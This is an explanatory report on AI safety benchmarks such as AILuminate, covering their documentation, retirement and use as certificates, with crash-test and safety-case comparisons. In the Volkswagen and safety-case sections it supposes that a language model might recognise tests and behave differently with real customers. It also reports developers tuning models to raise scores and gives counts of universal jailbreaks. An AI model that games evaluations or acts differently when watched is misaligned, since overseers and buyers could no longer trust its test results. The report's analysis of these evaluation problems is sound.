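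AILuminate would have trouble meeting two more of these standards. Under Standard 1.14, a test maker who combines several scores into one should give a rationale, and AILuminate's overall grade can hide a "Poor" grade for suicide and self-harm. Under Standard 1.18, anyone who claims that a certain score predicts adequate performance should report how people with that score actually perform. MLCommons would need comparable data from real users to support its description of "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety.

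AI developers have no obligation to follow these standards, and even psychologists follow them unevenly. Several studies have found low compliance with some of them, including those on how testing affects people and institutions.

### Forms for documenting a benchmark

AI researchers have mostly tried to prevent misuse by designing forms for the makers of datasets, models and benchmarks to fill in. Two of the best known are datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, and model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the following year. One question on a datasheet is whether there are tasks for which people should not use the dataset. A model card lists a model's intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses.

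Vidgen and colleagues included a brief datasheet for v0.5. But a datasheet describes a set of prompts, and the greater danger with a safety benchmark is that someone misreads the score. For example, the makers of a hypothetical set of fraud prompts could warn developers not to train on them. That would be a good answer to the datasheet's question about when not to use the prompts, but it wouldn't tell readers that a low failure rate doesn't make a chatbot safe.

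*BenchmarkCards* (2024) proposes a form for benchmarks with fields for the goal, the intended users, the known limitations and out-of-scope uses, which it defines as "Applications or interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark". Because the definition includes interpretations, the out-of-scope field comes closest to Standard 1.3. For v0.5, the entry could have been "concluding that a system is safe". But the form doesn't require evidence that the intended interpretation is sound, so a confident maker could fill in every field and still mislead people.

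BetterBench, a checklist from Stanford researchers, scores benchmarks on how well their makers built and documented them. According to Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), it has 14 criteria for design, 11 for implementation, 19 for documentation and three for maintenance. The criteria include whether domain experts took part and whether users can send feedback. The researchers also consider clarity about purpose and scope part of a benchmark's quality. But a high score shows only that the makers did careful work. For example, a well-documented hate speech test is still the wrong test for a bank worried about fraud.

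Government bodies have started to write guidance too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first public draft of voluntary guidance on 30 January 2026. The draft covers defining an objective, choosing a benchmark for it, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims, report uncertainty and avoid generalising beyond the intended scope.

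This is similar to what the psychologists ask for, but NIST addresses it mainly to the technical staff who run a benchmark, who may know its limits less well than the people who built it. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. In early 2026, it was still asking the public when they are more or less useful than other methods, a question that matters to buyers.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI testing bodies, published best practices for automated evaluations in July. The document explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes refusal testing, which checks whether a model turns down harmful requests, because the network considers it a kind of red teaming. Much of what safety benchmarks do is close to refusal testing, so the document offers little help to people who want to know what a safety score means. The network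 may have had good reasons to begin with less contested topics.

The newest of these formats is meant to avoid giving people another form to fill in. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that gathers existing information about benchmarks, models and test runs into one record. Its default view has a short plain-language note on what each benchmark measures, whom it is intended for and its main caveat. The site shows readers what information is missing, but does not grade the documentation or punish anyone for gaps.

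| Document | What it covers | Intended use | Excluded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERA, APA and NCME | Tests of people | The maker states the purpose, population and setting | The maker warns strongly against likely interpretations that lack evidence |
| Datasheets | Datasets | The maker explains why the dataset exists and what it could be used for | The maker lists unsuitable tasks |
| Model cards | Trained models | The developer lists the main uses and users | The developer lists uses that are out of scope |
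| *BenchmarkCards* | Benchmarks | The maker states the goal and intended users | The maker lists uses and interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark |
| BetterBench | Benchmarks | Clarity about purpose and scope counts towards quality | The maker explains the limitations |
| NIST draft | Evaluations that use benchmarks | The evaluator sets an objective before choosing a benchmark | The evaluator does not generalise beyond the intended scope |
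| Reuel and colleagues | Benchmarks, models and test runs | A line says whom the benchmark is for | A line gives the main caveat |

### What benchmark makers disclose

Yu and colleagues found that the makers of 198 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. These disclaimers cover issues such as evaluator errors, unstable model responses and the choice of prompts.

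Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) specify what the paper calls "the risks they uncover". The phrase is ambiguous but probably means the risks a benchmark leaves uncovered, because it appears under a recommendation to document blind spots and the examples that follow are mostly problems a benchmark fails to deal with. On that reading, at least 126 benchmarks (60%) come with an acknowledgment of uncertainty but don't specify what they leave out.

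A bank can do much more with a list of what a benchmark doesn't test than with a general disclaimer. If the documentation includes a warning that "results may vary", the bank learns that the 1.5% failure rate might be 1% or 2%. If the documentation lists conversations longer than one message as untested, the bank knows it has to test those itself. Yu and colleagues describe a similar case, a jailbreak benchmark whose makers acknowledge leaving out manipulation over several turns.

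Documentation looks even worse in the records that Reuel and colleagues collected. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in their 28-field schema, equivalent to three complete fields. But they take most benchmark descriptions from cards that another project generates automatically, and only 211 of their 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark therefore probably has no card, and its fields would be nearly empty even if its makers had documented it well in the original paper. The 10.7% shows how little of this information has reached a shared database, which is a problem for buyers, but it is poor evidence that the makers never wrote it down.

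They also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Without the temperature, a company that runs its chatbot at a high temperature can't tell whether the published failure rate applies to it. The original reports may include some settings that are missing from the database.

### MLCommons's rules and penalties

Nobody loses anything by leaving a datasheet field blank. MLCommons has more power over the companies that use its benchmark because it owns the AILuminate name and runs the official test.

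MLCommons set out its first rules with v0.5 of the benchmark. According to Vidgen and colleagues, publishers of AI systems may not train directly on or against the benchmark's prompts. If they later discover benchmark data in their training data, they must retract their results. The rules also discourage any technique likely to raise the score more than it raises safety. For example, a publisher may not tune its model to refuse questions on just the topics in the hazard list. MLCommons can exclude a system from the benchmark for this.

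Anyone who publishes results must state which version of the test they used. They must declare prominently that results from a retired version are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision making". They may still run a retired version for internal development, or for a scientific paper that also reports results from the newest version. If they alter a system after testing it, they must present it as untested.

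The wording of the obsolete label suggests that results from a current version may be used for safety assessment. But v0.5 was the current version when MLCommons wrote the rule, and MLCommons said in the same paper that v0.5 should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems. MLCommons presumably wrote the label with later versions in mind.

Vidgen and colleagues write that MLCommons can enforce the rules by restricting the use of its trademarks, correcting the public record in a statement, or permanently banning the system under test, even if the violation was accidental. Because the ban applies to the system, it would hurt a company less if it was about to replace that system anyway.

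### What a company may say about its grade

As of November 2025, MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* set detailed rules for statements about AILuminate. A company that wants to mention its overall grade must name the exact system, the full name of the benchmark, its version and the language. It must also give the date on which it looked up the result and add a trademark notice. The invented statements in this table show how the rules work:

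| Statement | Does it comply? |
|---|---|
| An advert gives the official grade with all the required details | Yes |
| An advert says only "Rated Very Good by AILuminate" | No |
| An advert gives a grade from the practice test | No |
| An internal memo gives a practice grade, names the test and calls the result unofficial | Yes |
| A company compares its English v1.0 grade with a rival's English v1.0 grade | Yes |
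| A company compares its English grade with a rival's French grade | No |
| A company compares its grade with a rival's score on another organisation's safety test | No |
| A company combines several official results, cites each one and explains its method | Yes, if it doesn't call the combined result official |
| "MLCommons recommends our chatbot" | No |
| A company calls its product "AILuminate Assistant" | No |

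These rules would prevent several of the problems described earlier. Readers can use the version number to find out which reference system the grade depends on. The ban on practice results stops a company from running the practice test 20 times and advertising the best grade.

But a company can follow every rule and still leave readers with the wrong idea. In MLCommons's own sample sentence, an imaginary chatbot achieved "Very Good" on the English benchmark for general-purpose chat models. The sentence omits the failure rate, the grades for individual hazards, and the explanation on MLCommons's results page that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk. The required footnote is about trademarks, but MLCommons could also require a sentence there about the benchmark's scope.

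The guidelines require all statements about results to be clear and correct, under a heading that forbids misrepresenting what the results mean. An advert that said "AILuminate has certified our chatbot as safe" would presumably break this rule. But the guidelines don't mention the words "safe" and "certified", and a marketing department is more likely to follow a list of banned phrases than a general duty to be correct.

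Some of the rules could also hinder criticism. If a university group ran the practice test on a chatbot and got a much worse grade than the official one, the guidelines, read literally, would prohibit the group from publishing that result. They would also prohibit a newspaper from comparing AILuminate grades with scores on another safety test, even if it explained the differences. It is unclear whether MLCommons could enforce either rule against them.

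Readers who spot a possible violation can report it to MLCommons by email. The guidelines don't explain what happens next or list any penalties, although a company that ignored them would risk a trademark dispute. Trademark rules are also less effective against companies that don't use the trademark. A company could advertise that its chatbot was rated very good on "a leading industry benchmark" without naming the benchmark.

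### When a benchmark has expired

MLCommons labels its retired benchmark versions, but most benchmark makers have no procedure for doing so. Li and colleagues write that the field lacks established norms for when and how to retire a benchmark, or for signalling that it is no longer useful. Researchers keep citing old benchmarks and reusing their data long after conditions have changed.

Some benchmarks stop being useful because their prompts leak into training data, or because nearly every model gets a top score and the test no longer separates them. Safety benchmarks can also become outdated as the world changes. Li and colleagues give the example of hate speech, whose targets and vocabulary shift over time. A chatbot might get a perfect score by refusing every prompt in a 2024 collection, but still repeat an insult that people invented in 2026.

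When software developers want people to stop using an old library (a package of code that other programs rely on), they can publish a deprecation notice and point to a newer version. Benchmark makers could do the same, but this would be only a partial solution because they often don't know who uses their work and may not know whom to tell.

Stanford HAI explains that BetterBench has no criteria for retirement because researchers can't evaluate how well a benchmark has been retired while it is still active. BetterBench only suggests that makers tell the people affected about their plans, archive the data, code and documentation, and mark the benchmark as retired. Even psychologists have little guidance on the whole process of revising a test, although new editions appear regularly.

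Reuel and colleagues created a field that shows whether a benchmark is active, deprecated or superseded. In June 2026 it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though some of them may have expired. The website was new, and it relies on volunteers to fill in this field because its software doesn't extract the information.

The clearest recent example involves coding benchmarks rather than safety benchmarks. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and for SWE-bench Pro in July. Anyone who follows AI news can learn from such an announcement that a major developer no longer trusts the scores. But other companies can keep running the benchmark, and their earlier announcements still contain the old scores with no label to warn readers. A buyer who reads one a year later may never hear about OpenAI's decision.

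It would be better if a benchmark's maker or an independent body decided when the benchmark should no longer be used. A developer may have good reasons for dropping a test, but it may also be tempted to drop one on which its rivals do well. Outsiders can check a developer's reasons more easily for coding tests than for safety tests. If a coding benchmark rejects a program, someone can run the program to see whether it works. To check a claim that a hate speech benchmark is out of date, people first have to agree on what counts as hate speech now.

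A benchmark can be updated instead of retired. Yu and colleagues point to some benchmarks that add current material from news and forums, and others that repeat human evaluations every two months. Updates keep the test closer to real-world conditions, but the scores then need dates as well as version numbers. Updates also cost money every year, and funding may be hard to find once the original paper is out.

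### Do warnings change what people do?

The studies discussed so far give more evidence about whether people write warnings than about whether anyone follows them. Yu and colleagues counted caveats in papers, and Li and colleagues talked to people who build benchmarks. Neither group tested whether a buyer who reads a warning makes a different decision.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people from technical and policy roles. The policy interviewees said that people in their field need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical details. This suggests that a caveat beside the score is more likely to be noticed than one on page 25 of a paper. Participants generally liked the researchers' website, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. But people can like a page and still misunderstand it, and the researchers have not yet run the systematic usability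 tests they plan.

There is also reason to doubt that more forms will help. Reuel and colleagues note that few people have adopted documentation that evaluators must fill in by hand. They count model cards as an exception, and these spread partly because developers could host them wherever they published their models. That convenience may have mattered as much as the importance of the questions on the cards.

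Some restrictions, such as the anonymity of the v0.5 results, work whether or not anyone reads a warning. MLCommons could also move the grades of retired versions from its main results page to an archive. But such measures also hinder people who would use the information sensibly, such as a researcher who wants to know which models have improved.

The warning in v0.5 was unusually blunt and appeared in the executive summary, so researchers could use v0.5 to study whether such warnings reduce misuse. They could count how many of the papers and company documents that have used the benchmark since April 2024 treat its results as evidence that a system is safe. A similar count for a benchmark without such a warning would provide a rough comparison. If people misused v0.5 less often, the warning might be the reason, or they might have had less to misuse because the published results were anonymous.

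## Could a benchmark ever support a certificate?

A bank that takes the warnings about benchmarks seriously still has to choose a chatbot. When AILuminate launched, MLCommons president Peter Mattson told insideHPC that companies were building AI into their products but had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety". He said AI models needed industry-standard testing, just as cars and planes do.

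Without a shared test, the bank has only each seller's claims and the results that seller chose to publish. AIwire reported that Mattson credited rigorous measurement with making cars and aircraft as reliable as people now expect. He also thought benchmarks such as ImageNet, an image recognition test, had helped make AI capable. If so, measurement might also help make AI safe.

MLCommons added another argument in February 2026. A company can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, but the standard sets procedures and doesn't specify what to measure. A developer could follow them all and still sell a chatbot that explains how to commit robbery, whereas a benchmark would at least test the chatbot itself.

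Buyers seem to want outside checks, which makes it more important that a certificate doesn't overstate what the tests found. The British Standards Institution (BSI) cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

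### Objections to certifying by benchmark

If safety depends on the whole deployment, as Kasneci and Kasneci argue, the bank's customers learn little from a certificate for the model alone. A certificate could also cover the bank's instructions, filter and staff, but the tests would be harder to run. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. A certifier can therefore get fairly repeatable results by testing the model alone, but nobody uses it by itself, and results for the system that customers use would be less repeatable.

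A certificate can also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that every model tested did worse when testers used jailbreaks, including several leading models rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate. A certificate based on ordinary prompts would be little help to the bank once somebody posted a new jailbreak online.

The objection that worries me-too buyers least, and perhaps should worry them most, is that people stop looking.

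A company that picks a chatbot because its competitors use it will welcome a certificate that says the chatbot is safe. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how people's reliance on a system that is usually right grows faster than the evidence justifies, because serious failures are too rare to correct it. They illustrate this with a schematic graph, not measurements. A certificate could plausibly make this overreliance worse, since an employee who used to check the chatbot's advice might assume that someone else had already checked it.

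Certifiers of other products deal with these problems by limiting the scope, setting an expiry date and repeating the checks, which works well for narrow claims. For example, an independent body could certify that one version of the bank's chatbot, with its filter on, gave unsafe responses to fewer than 1% of 5,000 secret prompts about account theft. To certify that the chatbot is safe, the body would need evidence connecting those prompts to what happens to customers, similar to the evidence car makers have connecting their tests to what happens on the road.

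### What crash-test stars mean

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) awards new American cars up to five stars, shown on the window sticker, to help buyers compare them. The stars are not a certificate, and a car with one star is legal to sell. Separate federal standards set the legal minimum, and manufacturers certify their own cars against them. Under ISO/IEC 17000, this self-certification is a declaration, not a certification. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, but it tests some afterwards and can order a recall.

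The star tests are tougher than the legal ones. In the side-impact star test, a barrier hits the car at 38.5 miles an hour, compared with about 33.5 in the legal test, so it has about a third more energy. NHTSA converts the forces on the dummies into a probability of injury and compares this with a fixed baseline of 15%. AILuminate's grades also depend on a baseline, but it can change with each version. With a fixed baseline, every car's rating can improve, but as a result most new cars now get four or five stars, so the ratings don't help buyers much.

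Mattson's comparison with cars therefore supports a shared test for buyers, a legal minimum and an authority that can order recalls, but not certification by benchmark. Planes are a better example of certification, because a new type of airliner does need a certificate. But the authorities review design analyses, ground tests and flight tests before they issue one, and they don't base the decision on any single score.

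Crash tests are informative because a wall exerts the same forces in a laboratory as beside a road, and a car doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Experiments on human bodies have shown roughly how much force causes which injuries. In 1994 NHTSA's Charles Kahane also compared test results with deaths in head-on collisions between cars of similar weight. Drivers of cars with good test scores had a 20% to 25% lower risk of dying than drivers of cars with poor ones.

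A similar study of chatbots might compare fraud losses at banks with high-scoring and low-scoring chatbots. It would need fraud records that identify the exact model and version, and banks have little reason to publish those. Crashes are also less varied than conversations. Most crashes are front, side or rear impacts or rollovers, and nobody could write such a short list of the ways a chatbot might hurt someone.

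Even so, car makers have tuned their products to the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The changes had made drivers safer but had helped passengers much less.

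### The Volkswagen test

The US Environmental Protection Agency had certified that Volkswagen's diesel cars met its emissions limits, and in the laboratory they did. But Volkswagen had installed software that detected official tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. On the road, the software cut back the emissions controls, and the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

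Repeating the official emissions test would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limits. Regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015. The European Union later added road tests to its approval process.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Prosecuting dishonest developers would therefore not be enough to protect a chatbot's certificate. The certifier would also have to examine real conversations or mix test requests into the chatbot's normal traffic. Either would be harder than measuring exhaust fumes, because somebody has to judge every response and protect customers' privacy.

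### Using a benchmark as a floor

A more modest proposal is to use a benchmark as a minimum standard, so that failing rules a system out and passing only lets it go on to further checks. The reasoning is that one confirmed failure proves more than a pass. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit in Berkeley, published such a standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that a leading model should be able to withstand.

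According to FAR.AI, a model that fails the tests can be broken with publicly documented techniques that other leading developers already defend against. A model that passes may still be insecure, because the first version of the tests leaves out more complex and expensive attacks. The tests also don't show how useful the resulting answers would be to an attacker.

FAR.AI also tested four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. It found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI warned that finding none did not certify those two models as secure. Having no universal jailbreaks turn up in testing is a low standard, but it is still useful because two of the four models fell far short of it.

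This is a much better label than v0.5's "low risk", because it makes clear what a failure means and implies little about a pass. Developers also can't call the standard impossible, since their competitors can defend against the same attacks. Somebody still has to decide which uses to rule out for a failing model, since a bank might reasonably use one to sort invoices on a system that strangers can't reach. The standard has to get stricter as attackers improve, and it needs a companion test for false refusals.

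### From a score to a safety case

After a chatbot has met the minimum standard, someone still has to show that it is suitable for a particular job. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically made this kind of argument in safety cases. Kasneci and Kasneci want developers to replace or extend benchmark-only evaluations with safety cases. They use "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test but that people take as evidence of broader safety.

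Suppose the bank claims that at most ten unsafe responses about getting into other people's accounts will reach customers each month. The model failed on 1.5% of the benchmark's prompts in this category, and the bank cautiously uses 2%, the upper end of the 95% interval. It expects 2,000 such requests a month and a filter that stops 80% of unsafe responses:

2,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 8

Eight is below the limit, but the calculation depends on several assumptions:

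| Assumption | Further evidence the bank needs | Example of how it could fail | Unsafe responses a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator model catches nearly all unsafe responses | People relabel a sample, including responses it passed | It catches only two thirds | 12 |
| Real requests are no harder than the benchmark's prompts | Tests based on the bank's own logs, including long conversations | The model fails on 4% of real requests | 16 |
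| The filter stops 80% of this model's unsafe responses | A test of the model and filter together | It stops 60% | 16 |
| Customers send 2,000 such requests a month | Monthly counts from the logs | A scam becomes popular and requests double | 16 |
| The model behaves the same way with customers as in tests | Checks on real conversations | It recognises the benchmark | Unknown |

If the evaluator and the filter are both as bad as in these examples, 24 unsafe responses get through, so the claim is false even though the benchmark score hasn't changed.

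Kasneci and Kasneci also ask for evidence about people, a history of incidents, a statement of the remaining risk and enough access for auditors. The bank could check whether its staff notice suspicious transfers planted as a test. It would also have to state that it expects about eight unsafe responses a month. After launch, the bank could compare the benchmark score with the number of incidents. If it found 30 unsafe responses in a month, it would know that at least one of its assumptions was wrong.

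Developers have begun to adopt the idea of safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further for reinforcement learning, a stage of development in which a model learns from rewards. It said that structured safety documentation should be required before any such training run of a frontier model continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to bring them up to the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

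The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that those guidelines don't cover deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which is useful scrutiny but not independent certification.

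### When a safety case is only paperwork

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise and missed the dangers that led to the fire.

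The bank could make the same mistake by announcing a launch date and then asking someone to fill in the table. That would be harder if the bank set the limit of ten responses before testing and paid an outsider to attack its assumptions. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend deciding in advance which failures will stop a launch or reverse it. But a safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and a bad assumption in it may get less attention than a bad benchmark score.

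### Certificates that already exist

MLCommons doesn't appear to have a certificate yet. Its AILuminate Global Assurance Program, announced in February 2026, is supposed to include official testing and a "risk label" that sums up benchmark results for non-specialists. The announcement invited organisations to start using risk labels when they assess suppliers, although it described creating the label as an aim of the program. There was no public sign of a launch by December.

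EuroSafeAI, a group in Zurich, has issued certificates based on benchmarks. Its *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades 17 models on matters such as human rights and historical accuracy, and marks the results as preliminary and indicative. Its *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gives the model a B, with a score of 78 out of 100 and the rating "Good", although one of the four category scores is 63, a C. A buyer would still have to find out whether a B is good enough for a particular use.

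BSI keeps testing and certification further apart. In October 2026 it announced a scheme that tests finished chatbots and similar applications for correctness, toxicity and other properties. Customers get an independent evaluation of the results, according to Biometric Update. A separate scheme leads to a certificate, but it assesses how well a company manages a product's risks. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates also cover management. Gauthier and Leist explain in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite models. A hurried buyer could easily mistake it for a certificate for the models themselves.

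AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, is the closest thing to a working certificate based on tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC identifies gaps in a company's safeguards, helps to fix them and tests the agent against realistic attacks, and an auditor then examines the evidence, according to *What is AIUC-1* (2026) by Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit for the scheme. The certificate lasts 12 months and requires new technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a certified company.

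KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent platform aIQ Capture had received a certificate after more than 900 technical tests. KPMG described the certificate as independent validation of the platform's "security, reliability and governance controls", but did not say how many tests the platform failed. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, which advertises BSI's audits for the scheme, makes the larger claim that certification helps companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real-world use. An agent could have all the required controls and still not be safe enough for a particular bank.

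In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser recommends treating the audit report as useful evidence and checking exactly which agent, tools and model versions it covers. The seller chooses the agent and the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

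AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This is a real incentive to test properly, although it is weaker for harms that never lead to a claim. After a few years, AIUC could also compare its test results with its insurance claims to see whether agents that did well in the tests caused fewer losses, much as Kahane did with cars.
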